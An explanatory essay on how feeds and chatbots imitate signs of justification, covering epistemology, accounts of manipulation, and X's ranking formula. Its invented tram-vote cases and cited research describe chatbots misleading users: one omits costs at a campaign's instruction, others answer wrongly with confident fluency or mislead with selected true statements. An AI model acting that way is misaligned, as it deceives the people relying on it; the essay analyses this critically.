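# How recommender systems and generated text imitate justification

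## What justification is and how people recognise it

In philosophy, justification means the grounds that make a belief reasonable to hold. People rarely examine those grounds themselves and instead look for signs that someone else has, such as a cited study, a medical degree, or agreement among people who seem unconnected. Recommender systems, which choose the posts users see on social platforms, and language models, which write text on request, now strongly influence where these signs appear. Both can show a reader these signs when the support behind them is missing, and the reader may then become convinced of something without good grounds.

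Suppose a woman who sleeps badly reads in a post on her feed that taking a magnesium tablet an hour before bed makes people fall asleep a third faster. The post is well written, names two journal articles and has eleven thousand likes. She asks a chatbot, which gives the same answer in four clear paragraphs with its own references. By now she is sure, and orders the tablets.

She has not opened any of the articles, and the people who liked the post may not have either. The chatbot may have learned its answer from posts like the one she had just read, in which case she has consulted one source twice. The claim might still be true, but justification depends on how well it is supported, not on how sure she feels.

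A person can also have good grounds for a belief without using them. Clayton Littlejohn (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, gives the case of Alice, whose evidence supports the belief that house prices will rise, although she has never thought the matter through. There is justification for her to believe this, but if she comes to believe it, her belief is justified only if she bases it on the right things. Similarly, if the two articles on magnesium are sound, the woman with insomnia can reach good grounds with one click, but she does not use them if she bases her belief on the number of likes.

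### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers disagree about what justification is. Internalists hold that a person "is or can be aware" of the basis of her belief, in the words of an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Some internalists count whatever she could find by reflection, and others count her whole mental life, but both views imply that two people with identical mental lives have justification for the same beliefs. Externalists deny this because they think facts outside a person's view can make a difference. The best-known externalist theory is Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief has justification if the process that produced it, such as eyesight, memory or sound reasoning, tends to produce true beliefs. The believer does not need to know that the process is reliable.

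The stock objection to externalism comes from Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 described Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expected most people to judge that Norman's belief is not justified. Amia Srinivasan answers with a case meant to support externalism. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, comes away from a friendly dinner certain that her host is racist. She cannot name anything he did to suggest it, but he is racist, and she picked up on cues too slight to recall. Srinivasan thinks Nour's belief is justified and counts as knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many externalists take a middle position, requiring both a reliable process and some condition on the believer's own perspective.

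The dispute between internalists and externalists matters when justification can be imitated. Suppose two readers see identical posts, one written by a pharmacist who had read the trials and the other made to look the same by someone who had read nothing. Both readers have the same reasons available to them, so an internalist must judge them the same way. An externalist can say that the second reader lacks justification because of where her post came from. An internalist has to locate any problem in what she knows, or could have worked out, about how easily anyone can make such a post. Once she knows this, she has an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop trusting her grounds but not a reason to think the claim false. Internalists and externalists then agree about her.

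*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) applies both concepts to chatbots. Hila argues that a language model can be a reliable channel, so a person who believes its answers may have externalist justification. But the model has no access to the reasons why its answers hold, and neither does a user who simply accepts them. Hila does not ask everyone to check everything. Commuters are right to cross a bridge without knowing structural engineering, because engineers somewhere applied the full standard and could revise it if it failed. Hila fears that the engineers will also start to accept answers without knowing the reasons for them. The paper, dated November 2024, also claims that models only pass on what people have already reasoned through. That is no longer true, since models have produced new proofs, but the worry about users does not depend on it.

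*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) objects to relying on internalist tests here at all. It criticises a framework by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that separates people from models by inner capacities, such as keeping track of one's own beliefs or withholding judgment. The paper grants that those capacities matter to whether a model is a knower like a human being, but argues that they settle much less about whether it can do a useful job within a wider practice of producing knowledge. The second question is the pressing one for the woman with insomnia. She needs the chatbot's answers on sleep to be right, and some way of telling whether they are, even if the chatbot does not understand sleep.

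### Why people go by signs

Everyone depends on what other people tell them. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) observe that others are wrong about as often as we are and know things we do not, so trusting them should benefit us. But their interests differ from ours, and sometimes misleading us suits them. Sperber and colleagues propose that humans therefore have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. This vigilance is compatible with trust, just as people can walk through a crowded street without fear of collision because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else.

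Checking a claim takes effort, and people seem to make that effort when the answer concerns them. An older view, that people believe first and check afterwards, drew support from an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. They told participants that they would learn Hopi words, showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each with the word TRUE or FALSE. Participants whom the experimenters distracted at that moment later tended to remember false sentences as true. But these false sentences had no consequences for anyone. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the design in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared.

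Listeners check whether the speaker is competent on the topic and means well towards the audience. They also check the content. According to Sperber and colleagues, understanding a sentence already calls up a few related beliefs, and a clash with them triggers doubt. Someone who has heard that magnesium relaxes muscles will feel no clash when she reads that it brings sleep. A speaker who expects resistance can offer an argument, and the listener can accept the conclusion because it follows from premises she already grants, whatever she thinks of the speaker. Sperber and colleagues call several of their own assumptions speculative, but the division between source and content has remained a useful way to sort what people look for.

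Epistemic criteria are signs that people use to judge whether a claim is well supported. Each works only under a condition. Agreement is a reason to believe something if the people who agree reached their view independently. Often they did not, and an idea spreads because many people already repeat it. A credential such as a doctorate rests on a long chain of examinations by people better qualified than the public, and is only as reliable as those examinations. Sperber and colleagues also counted a high Google ranking as a criterion, since Google treats links from other sites as votes for a page's worth. They thought vigilance works tolerably well face to face but is "short-sighted" across a whole population, where nobody can see how many people are repeating the same source.

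Experiments confirm that such signs influence people, though not consistently. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants' judgements depended on whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source, but pictures that proved nothing had no effect. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz on ease of reading, in which people saw statements in black or yellow ink on white. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not the statements were true. Later attempts to make statements easier to read, for instance by changing the contrast, have had mixed results, according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*; repeating a statement raises belief in it much more reliably.

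People also rely on signs to decide when to stop checking. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) starts from the fact that nobody has time to investigate most questions fully, so everyone needs a rough rule for when to stop. Nguyen proposes that the feeling of clarity serves as this rule, since people keep thinking while they are confused and move on when a matter feels clear. The feeling has to be easier to get than real understanding, or it would save no effort, and this difference lets others exploit it. Real understanding lets a person sort new cases quickly and explain them to others. Anyone who wants a belief accepted can make it just as easy to apply and explain. They have an advantage over an honest teacher, because the belief doesn't have to fit the facts and the imitation only has to last until the audience stops looking. This can also happen without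 bad intent, which Nguyen illustrates with an excellent pastry shop that is a hostile environment for a dieter even though the baker means no harm.

Errors of this kind last longest where nothing exposes them. Engineers learn that a theory of bridges is wrong when bridges fall, but someone who wrongly believes that a supplement helps them sleep may never find out, because their sleep varies from night to night anyway. Nguyen presents the proposal as a plausible hypothesis that still needs experiments.

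### How much a sign is worth

A sign is informative if it turns up more often with true claims than with false ones. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = share of true claims with the sign ÷ share of false claims with the sign

At a ratio of 1 the sign carries no information. To apply it, a person expresses her belief as odds and multiplies:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

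Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of true claims in health posts come with references and 30% of false ones do. A true claim is then three times as likely to have a reference as a false one. A reader who thought a claim as likely true as false should move to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, when she sees a reference. Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 claims, half of them true, 450 true ones and 150 false ones have references, so 75% of the 600 claims with references are true.

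Now let references become easy to imitate, so that 95% of true claims have them and 85% of false ones.

| | Before imitation | After imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of references | 3 | about 1.12 |
| Belief, from 50%, when references are present | 75% | about 53% |
| Belief, from 50%, when references are absent | 12.5% | 25% |
| Share of all claims without references | 40% | 10% |

References used to justify raising confidence in a claim from 50% to 75%, but now they justify raising it only to about 53%. A reader who trusts references as much as before will still go to 75%, which is 22 points too high. Honest writers cannot fix this by citing more, because 85% of false claims carry references too. Even if every true claim carried references, true claims would be only 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, times as likely as false ones to have them. A missing reference is still a fair reason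 for doubt, but few claims will lack one.

The same arithmetic applies to the chatbot's agreement with the post. If the post and the chatbot's agreement were independent signs with a ratio of 3 each, together they would take the reader from even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the chatbot would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, because it drew on the same posts, its agreement has a ratio of 1 and her odds should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%.

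A sign of justification is usually more common among true claims than false ones because it takes effort to produce. Finding a study that supports a true claim takes some work, and finding one for a false claim should take more, or be impossible. When anyone can produce the sign with almost no effort, the share of false claims that have it rises towards the share of true claims that do. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) makes this argument about fluent prose. A person who writes fluently on a technical subject has generally had to learn it, but a language model writes fluently even when it is wrong. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals" because the fluency is real but carries none of the information it would carry in a human.

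People have long discounted claims that take little effort to make. Maynard hypothesizes that they might not discount a chatbot's answers in the same way, because advertising looks like it took little effort and comes from somebody with something to sell, whereas a chatbot's answer looks like the product of effort and the chatbot has no visible stake. Maynard allows that people may adjust, as they learned to do with advertisements over the twentieth century. Users can also have good reason to trust a fluent model. If a user knows that it answers nine in ten questions of a certain kind correctly, they have good grounds for 90% confidence in its next answer to such a question. Those grounds come entirely from the model's record, so polished prose should not raise the user's confidence further.

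### Recommender systems and language models

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will do. Many on social platforms aim for engagement, meaning actions the platform can measure, such as likes, replies, reposts and viewing time. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that a process built to capture attention, unlike peer review, is not designed to establish facts, so any truth in what it promotes is accidental. The section on X's feed explains how one such system scores posts.

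A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, estimating how likely each possible next token is and then picking one. A chatbot is a language model set up for conversation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a further stage of training for many chatbots. People rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Often a second model, trained to predict those ratings, does most of the scoring. A rating records what a person thought of an answer, so accuracy affects it only as far as that person could judge it.

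## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Critics often say that feeds ranked for engagement and chatbots trained on ratings manipulate people. Whether that accusation is fair depends on what manipulation is. Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by offering reasons or evidence that she can inspect and reject, and hardly anyone objects to it. Manipulation bypasses, tricks or disregards her assessment of reasons, and philosophers disagree about which of these defines it.

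Three invented examples, all set in a town about to vote on a new tram line, will help to compare the definitions. In one week, Ada's feed shows her nine posts, each from a different account, claiming that building the line will close the high street for three years. The system picks these posts because people like her react to them, and nobody at the platform has checked the claim. Ben questions a chatbot run by the campaign for the tram. Everything it tells him about shorter journeys, cleaner air and new jobs is true, but the campaign has instructed it to leave out the cost and the noise. Cleo asks a general-purpose chatbot how much the tram would add to her yearly local tax, and it answers £40 in a clear, confident paragraph. The council's figure is £140, and nobody intended the chatbot to get it wrong.

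### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily notice it by asking herself what was affecting her.

One account defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion and coercion are morally almost opposites, but both are open, because a person who hears an argument or a threat usually knows what the speaker is trying to do. People live under countless influences without feeling manipulated because they can usually see them and include them when they explain their own choices. They can't include a hidden influence, which is why someone who discovers one later feels manipulated. A manipulator can lie, but can also play on emotions or on biases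 such as the tendency to go along with what others seem to have decided. By this definition, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, though the benefit may justify it, whereas a nutrition label is not.

The definition fits online services because they hold detailed records of people's weaknesses and because regular users stop noticing the services. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "defeated". Facebook said it had never used such detection to target advertisements at them.

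But people also manipulate each other in plain sight. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, discusses Anne Barnhill's example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father repeatedly tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. Klenk adds the example of Zaire, an online marketer who knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She tries to ignore them but begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Susser and colleagues anticipated examples like Janice's and suspect that such manipulators tried to hide their strategy and failed. They argue that once a person knows about an influence, it becomes an ordinary part of her deliberation. This may be true of Janice, but Zaire understands the advertisements and they still sway her.

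Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's flattery, the definition implies that there was no manipulation. Lawmakers might then prefer to teach the public to be alert, which is easier than restraining companies. Susser and colleagues can reply that the salesman tried to manipulate and failed. Their proposals include limits on data collection, and they doubt that notifying people is enough.

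This definition requires an intention, so a machine cannot meet it by itself. Ada's feed would be a tool of manipulation only if somebody at the platform meant to exploit her covertly.

### Bypassing reason

The standard example of bypassing reason is an advertisement that makes people thirsty for Coke by flashing "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice, though this probably does not work in real life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why it is hard to build a definition on such cases. If manipulation must bypass reason entirely, the definition leaves out most everyday manipulation, since guilt trips and exaggerations give the target something to think about. The definition becomes too broad if any influence other than a reason counts as bypassing. Graphic warnings about smoking may give smokers no new information, and an applicant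 who dresses up for an interview gives little evidence of what he is like on other days, but few people would call either manipulative. Counting some emotional appeals as rational would exclude such cases, but we would still have to decide which appeals are manipulative.

Some philosophers now say that manipulation damages reasoning instead of bypassing it. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator turns the target's ability to respond to reasons against her. This describes misleading text better than bypassing does, because a paragraph can mislead only someone who thinks about what it says. It is hard to decide which reasons count, though, because someone can respond well to the reasons he has heard but badly to all the reasons there are.

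Bypassing happens in the target, so this account can apply to a system that has no intentions. But in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues show that an account that leaves intentions out can count too much as manipulation. In one case, another person triggers Daniel's sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The desire bypasses his reasoning, yet the other person has not manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues are optimistic that a revised account can include manipulative algorithms and exclude Daniel's case.

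### Trickery

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation resembles lying, which tries to give someone a false belief, but can also target desires, emotions and attention. For Noggle, manipulation is the attempt to make any of these mental states go wrong, for instance by provoking an emotion that does not suit the situation or by making someone dwell on a point that matters little to her choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Attention matters in Ada's case because nine posts about the high street can lead her to give it too much weight even if the claim is true.

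The hardest cases for this view involve pressure. A teenager who nags for a new phone until his parents give in has not tricked them. In 2025 Noggle responded with a broader theory, in which manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including giving in against one's better judgement. That covers some nagging, but parents may also reasonably decide that peace is worth the price of a phone. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition can cover every case and treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them essential. Noggle and Cohen are still arguing, in a debate that De Marco and Davies announced for September 2026 in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*.

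Supporters of the trickery view also disagree about who decides what counts as faulty. In 1996, Noggle held that the influencer does. By that standard, if the tram campaigners sincerely think the cost is too small to matter, they are not trying to give Ben a faulty picture. Other philosophers apply an objective standard, under which the campaigners' sincerity would not excuse the omission.

Noggle's definition of trickery requires an attempt, so a system without intentions cannot trick anyone in his sense. Dropping the word "attempt" would make the definition cover machines, but it would also count honest errors as manipulation, such as when a teacher misremembers a date.

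### Indifference

Klenk says a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and disregards whether the chosen method shows her any reasons for it. Klenk first called this carelessness, then changed the word to indifference because many manipulators plan carefully. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation by what explains the choice of method, so a manipulator does not need a mind. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping customers, whatever its designer intended. YouTube's "watch next" system picks videos because they serve a goal, regardless of whether they give the viewer a reason to watch, and Ada's feed works the same way.

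Klenk uses Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks this will win her the election. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating them, because she cares only about what works. Her voters may still form justified beliefs. If the arguments are sound and the voters accept them for that reason, their grounds are as good as if an honest politician had made the same case. Learning her motive would give them reason to check what she left out, but it would not make the arguments any worse.

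The main objection to the account is that it covers too much. Many sellers do not care whether they show buyers any reasons, and parents get small children to bed by whatever method works. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. This reply keeps the definition, but calling Ada's feed manipulative no longer shows that anything is wrong with it. Klenk also notes that the account risks classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative. The earlier paper had suggested that machines which cannot grasp what a reason is might be unable to influence people in any other way. The 2024 version allows that they might, because designers could choose a way of answering specifically to show users the reasons.

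### Influence without intentions

Software that tests many layouts and keeps whichever holds people longest may arrive at tricks that no designer thought of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have proposed calling this manipulation in a looser sense, or tracing it to designers' lack of care. Marcia Baron argues that even between people, manipulation requires only that someone aim to get their way and be reckless about how. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who makes neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents. Joan doesn't consciously mean to do this, but Manne thinks it is still manipulation.

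Joan has a hidden motive. But Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that the standard accounts of manipulation assume a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody can identify one. Graff concludes that manipulation is the wrong way to analyse the problem.

A platform could also argue that influence is unavoidable because every feed needs some order. Defenders of nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear without forbidding any, have argued the same way. The encyclopedia's counterexample is set on a crowded subway train. Passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse Jones, who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Likewise, some post has to come first in Ada's feed, but people at the platform decided to choose it by predicted reactions.

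### Epistemic autonomy and dependence on others

The usual objection to manipulation is that it undermines autonomy. For beliefs, this means epistemic autonomy, a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs by assessing reasons for herself. Epistemic autonomy must allow for help from others, since none of Ada, Ben and Cleo could work out the price of a tram line alone.

Epistemic autonomy must therefore include trusting others for good reasons. A patient can take her doctor's word about a drug and still be autonomous if she would stop trusting him once she learned he had lost his licence. Susser and colleagues similarly hold that people learn from those around them what it means to decide independently, and that an autonomous person must be able to reflect on her motives but need not do so every time.

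Theories of autonomy differ about what it requires. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, call a theory internalist if it makes autonomy depend on whether a person acts on motives she recognises as her own, and externalist if it makes autonomy depend on whether she responds to reasons that others would also accept. (These labels had a different meaning in the dispute about justification.) Relational theories also count the opportunities her surroundings give her. Ben weighed the facts and would stand by how he reached his view, so an internalist might find nothing wrong. But he cannot take the cost of the tram into account, because he never hears about it. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn against idealising autonomy, since research in psychology suggests context influences even choices that seem entirely personal. A feed's influence on Ada therefore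 does not prove that she has lost any autonomy.

In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Jeff Hancock make a related objection to Susser and colleagues. They argue that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so a researcher who finds manipulation online still has to test whether it reduced anyone's autonomy.

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that many nudges do not bypass reasoning, because they give people reasons. For example, more patients may choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than if she says that 10% die. Critics attribute this difference to bias. On Levy's view, the surgeon's wording can hint that she recommends the operation, and an expert's recommendation is a reason to choose it. In 2017 Levy also defended nudges that make people more receptive to evidence. Geoff Keeling replied that Levy had not shown that these nudges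 respect autonomy. Keeling, as quoted by Bonicalzi and colleagues, says that respect means treating people "as individuals capable of making informed decisions", and a nudge can improve someone's response to evidence without doing that.

A hint is a reason only if it reflects something the person giving it knows, but people may follow it even when it doesn't. The top post in Ada's feed looks like a recommendation, but the system put it there based on predicted reactions. If false claims about the tram are as likely to reach the top as true ones, the post's position has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives her no reason to believe the post.

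### Recommendations and authenticity

Recommendations can also affect whether people live as they would want to on reflection. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) discusses two parts of authenticity: understanding yourself and acting on desires that you endorse when you think about them.

Brown argues that feeds work against the first part because they learn from behaviour. A man who stops at a video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos, or think them a waste of time, or have looked up because his wife was talking to him. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which participants could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Although they had no financial incentive, 78% set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The experiment shows that many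 people use their phones more than they would choose to, but not which posts they would rather see.

Feeds may help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. Casey Doyle objects to people deferring to algorithms about their own minds, because it is up to people to make up their own minds. Brown replies that House did not defer, since the recommendations only raised a question that she answered herself.

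Such evidence can also mislead. Brown imagines Farah, who sees herself as a progressive Muslim and notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. The system chose them because of her neighbourhood in London, and she would have seen them however she behaved. But she decides that she must be behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her conservative relatives. Brown therefore wants recommendations to come with explanations, such as whether "users like you" means people who behave like you or people who live nearby. Brown also wants users to have more control, but admits that many ignore the controls they already have and that House would probably never have asked for those playlists. Apart from House's story, the examples are invented, so they don't show how often feeds inform people about themselves or mislead them.

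### Assessing the process as well as the outcome

A company testing its chatbot for manipulation needs a definition it can apply to text. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, offers one. It covers outputs that are likely to shape, strengthen or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Such an output is rationally persuasive if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of her decision-making. The paper's discussion borrows the definition by Susser and colleagues, which requires an intention, but its own definitions refer only to likely effects.

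El-Sayed and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what people believe or do after someone persuades them, and even good reasons can lead to it. For example, someone might use sound facts about nutrition to persuade a parent to serve a meal that the child turns out to be allergic to. Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning while someone is persuading them, and the researchers think only manipulation causes it.

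AI companies have mostly written rules about outcomes, such as bans on encouraging self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues want to assess the process of persuasion too, partly because outcomes vary widely from person to person. Advice to count calories can help one user and harm another who is already underweight. Outcomes also have many causes, which makes it hard to show what a chatbot contributed. A chatbot can adjust to a user's replies and influence her in small steps over a long time, so a check on the final result may come too late. The researchers also expect that preventing manipulation will prevent many bad outcomes, since poor reasoning tends to lead to bad choices.

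They add that manipulation is widely agreed to be harmful. But people who agree on that still disagree about what manipulation is. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites good research and also shames a client about his body. They also count a sound argument as manipulation in disguise if the listener cannot understand its terms, so an assessor cannot judge a text without knowing who will read it.

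### Comparing the verdicts

The table shows how each account applies to the tram vote. El-Sayed and colleagues cover recommender systems only when those systems work together with generative AI, so applying their definition to Ada's feed goes beyond the cases they cover.

| Account | Ada's feed | Ben's one-sided chatbot | Cleo's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Only if someone meant to exploit her covertly | Yes, if the campaign hides what it is doing | No |
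| Bypassing reason | Yes, so far as repetition alone convinces her | No, he weighs real reasons | No, unless fluency alone convinces her |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No, nobody is trying to mislead her | Yes, if the campaign itself thinks the picture misleading | No |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | Only if showing him reasons did not guide its choice of facts | Depends on what the training selected for |
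| Likely effect (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Yes, if the definition covers ranking | Partly, since the facts are relevant but selected | Probably yes |

In Ada's case, the accounts disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. If it does, the platform can defend itself by saying that its engineers only wanted more engagement. On Klenk's account, that defence would amount to admitting manipulation. A draft of the EU's AI Act that El-Sayed and colleagues quote combines both ideas. It prohibits "purposefully manipulative" techniques whose objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, so it is open to argument whether the ban covers a feed that nobody designed to mislead.

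Ben's case raises the question of whether disclosure is enough. If the chatbot announced that it belonged to the campaign and that it gave only one side, Ben would have a reason to look for the other side, but he still would not know what the tram costs. Under Klenk's definition, no one has to tell him, because the definition concerns only whether the method reveals reasons for what the manipulator wants. By this definition, a sincere campaigner who gives Ben real reasons to vote for the tram is not manipulating him, no matter how many reasons against it she leaves out. El-Sayed and colleagues, however, list cherry-picking among the features that can contribute to harmful persuasion, and researchers have since measured how chatbots mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering.

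On most of the accounts, the chatbot did not manipulate Cleo. It may have on Klenk's account, if it writes confidently because raters liked confident answers, and on the account by El-Sayed and colleagues, because its answer misrepresents the cost, regardless of intent. But her grounds for believing the £40 figure are the same whether the chatbot made an error or someone planted the number to win her vote. A ban on deliberate manipulation would not have helped her, but a link to the council's estimate would have if she had opened it.

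## How X's feed ranks posts and changes opinions

In the tram example, Ada's feed showed her nine posts about the high street because people like her react to such posts. The social platform X, formerly Twitter, has published the formula it uses to make such choices, first in March 2023 and in newer versions in 2026. It was the first major platform to do so, according to *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Researchers have since rebuilt the ranking in a simulation and run experiments on X's users.

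### How X scores a post

Twitter explained how the feed ranks posts in a 2023 blog post. Each time a user opens the "For You" feed, the system picks about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts. About half come from accounts the user follows. The system finds the rest by using the reactions of those accounts and of people with similar interests, and by sorting users and posts into about 145,000 communities. A simple statistical model, the light ranker, narrows the pool. For each remaining post, a neural network called the heavy ranker then estimates how likely the user is to take each of ten actions, such as replying, reposting or liking. The system then filters out some posts and adds advertisements. In 2023 it ran about five billion times a day, taking under 1.5 seconds each time.

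To order the posts, the system turns the predictions for each one into a single score:

S = Σ w·p

Here p is the predicted probability of an action, w is the weight X gives that action, and Σ adds up the results for all the actions. None of the predictions is about whether the post is true. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

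Suppose two posts compete for the top of Ada's feed. In post A, an engineer explains which streets the tram works would close and for how long. Post B is a photograph of a boarded-up shop with the caption "Our high street after the tram". The table uses invented probabilities and leaves out all other actions.

| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
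|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.40 | about 0.42 | about 0.38 |

With the 2023 weights, post A scores 0.27 for replies, 0.05 for reposts and 0.05 for likes, a total of 0.37. Post B scores 0.0675, 0.15 and 0.20 for the same actions, a total of about 0.42, so it ranks higher with a quarter of A's predicted replies. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, B's lead over A grows from 13% to 88%. A would rank higher only if the reply weight were above about 16.7.

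JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, describes a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts when the author and the user follow each other. With the resulting reply weight of 20, the engineer's explanation would beat the photograph by 0.50 to 0.45. Ada would therefore see the explanation first if she and each author followed each other, and the photograph first if both authors were strangers.

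The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of a reaction, not by the number of reactions. People often misread this, as in the claim that one report cancels 468 likes because the weight for a report is 468 times as large as the weight for a like. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, and without a large weight it would hardly affect the score.

By August 2026 the system predicted about sixty things for each post, including how many seconds the user would spend looking at it. Narayanan had been glad that the 2023 formula included no such prediction, because people pause over posts that they would never choose to repost. X stores the weights apart from the code because it changes them often, so any worked example describes the feed at one date. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a late-2026 thread by Mick, a user who reads each release, gives the weight of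 a like as 0.708. X did not release the trained models in 2023 because doing so would have violated users' privacy. Without them, outsiders cannot find out why a particular person saw a particular post.

### Quick reactions and considered ones

Li and Gao argue that the problem is adding the predictions together, whatever the weights. They divide reactions into fast ones, such as likes and reposts, which take one click and often no reading, and slow ones, such as replies and quote posts, for which a person has to read and write something. In a weighted sum, a post can make up for a lack of one kind with more of the other. At the 2023 weights, 27 extra percentage points of like probability raise a post's score as much as one extra percentage point of reply probability. New weights can change this rate, but posts can still substitute one kind of reaction for the other. Li and Gao prove that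 any formula that trades reactions off at fixed rates puts posts in the same order as some weighted sum.

This could help unreliable sources if their posts attract mostly quick reactions. Li and Gao looked for this pattern in roughly 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. They called a post low-credibility if it linked to a site on a list of misinformation sources, and high-credibility if it linked to a mainstream news outlet. Only 2.2% of the posts fit either category. Among posts with the same total engagement, low-credibility posts drew a smaller share of replies: 33.0% of their combined replies, reposts and quotes, compared with 46.4% for high-credibility posts.

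Researchers outside X cannot change one part of its ranking and see what happens, so Li and Gao built a simulation. They trained a smaller ranker on the election posts and adjusted the simulation until its reply counts resembled the real ones. They then ran 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts through it 100 times under each of several formulas.

The formula that worked best multiplies the usual score by a number between 0 and 1, which gets smaller as the predicted slow reactions fall below a threshold. Li and Gao call this a gate:

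gated score = S × σ((slow part of S − threshold) ÷ scale)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the threshold. The scale sets how steeply it rises. With an invented threshold of 0.2 and scale of 0.1, post A keeps 67% of its score, or 0.25, because its slow part is 0.27. Post B's slow part is only 0.0675, so it keeps 21%, or 0.09, and now ranks below A.

In the simulation, gates of this form reduced low-credibility posts' share of exposure by up to about 8%. Changing the weights did much less. Li and Gao tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74% of them favoured low-credibility posts more than the 2023 weights did. Even giving no weight to likes and reposts achieved only 6.9% of the gate's effect. The August 2026 weights made no significant difference.

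On X, the low-credibility posts received about a third as many impressions on average as the high-credibility ones. The gate would therefore widen the gap, although Li and Gao describe it as narrowing one. Despite the paper's title, these figures do not show misinformation reaching more people than reliable news. The simulation supports the narrower claim that posts from unreliable sites get more exposure than they would if X required some predicted replies or quotes before promoting a post.

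The labels also rate websites rather than individual claims, and a poor site can publish a true story. Li and Gao therefore had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts. The gate pushed misleading posts down slightly less than the others. They found the same pattern in 851 posts with Community Notes, which are fact-checks written by X's users. Li and Gao conclude that predicted engagement carries little information about whether a claim is true. As evidence of truth, a high score therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and rearranging the same predictions cannot add the missing information. Adding a classifier that read the text helped, though Li and Gao offer that only as a proof of concept.

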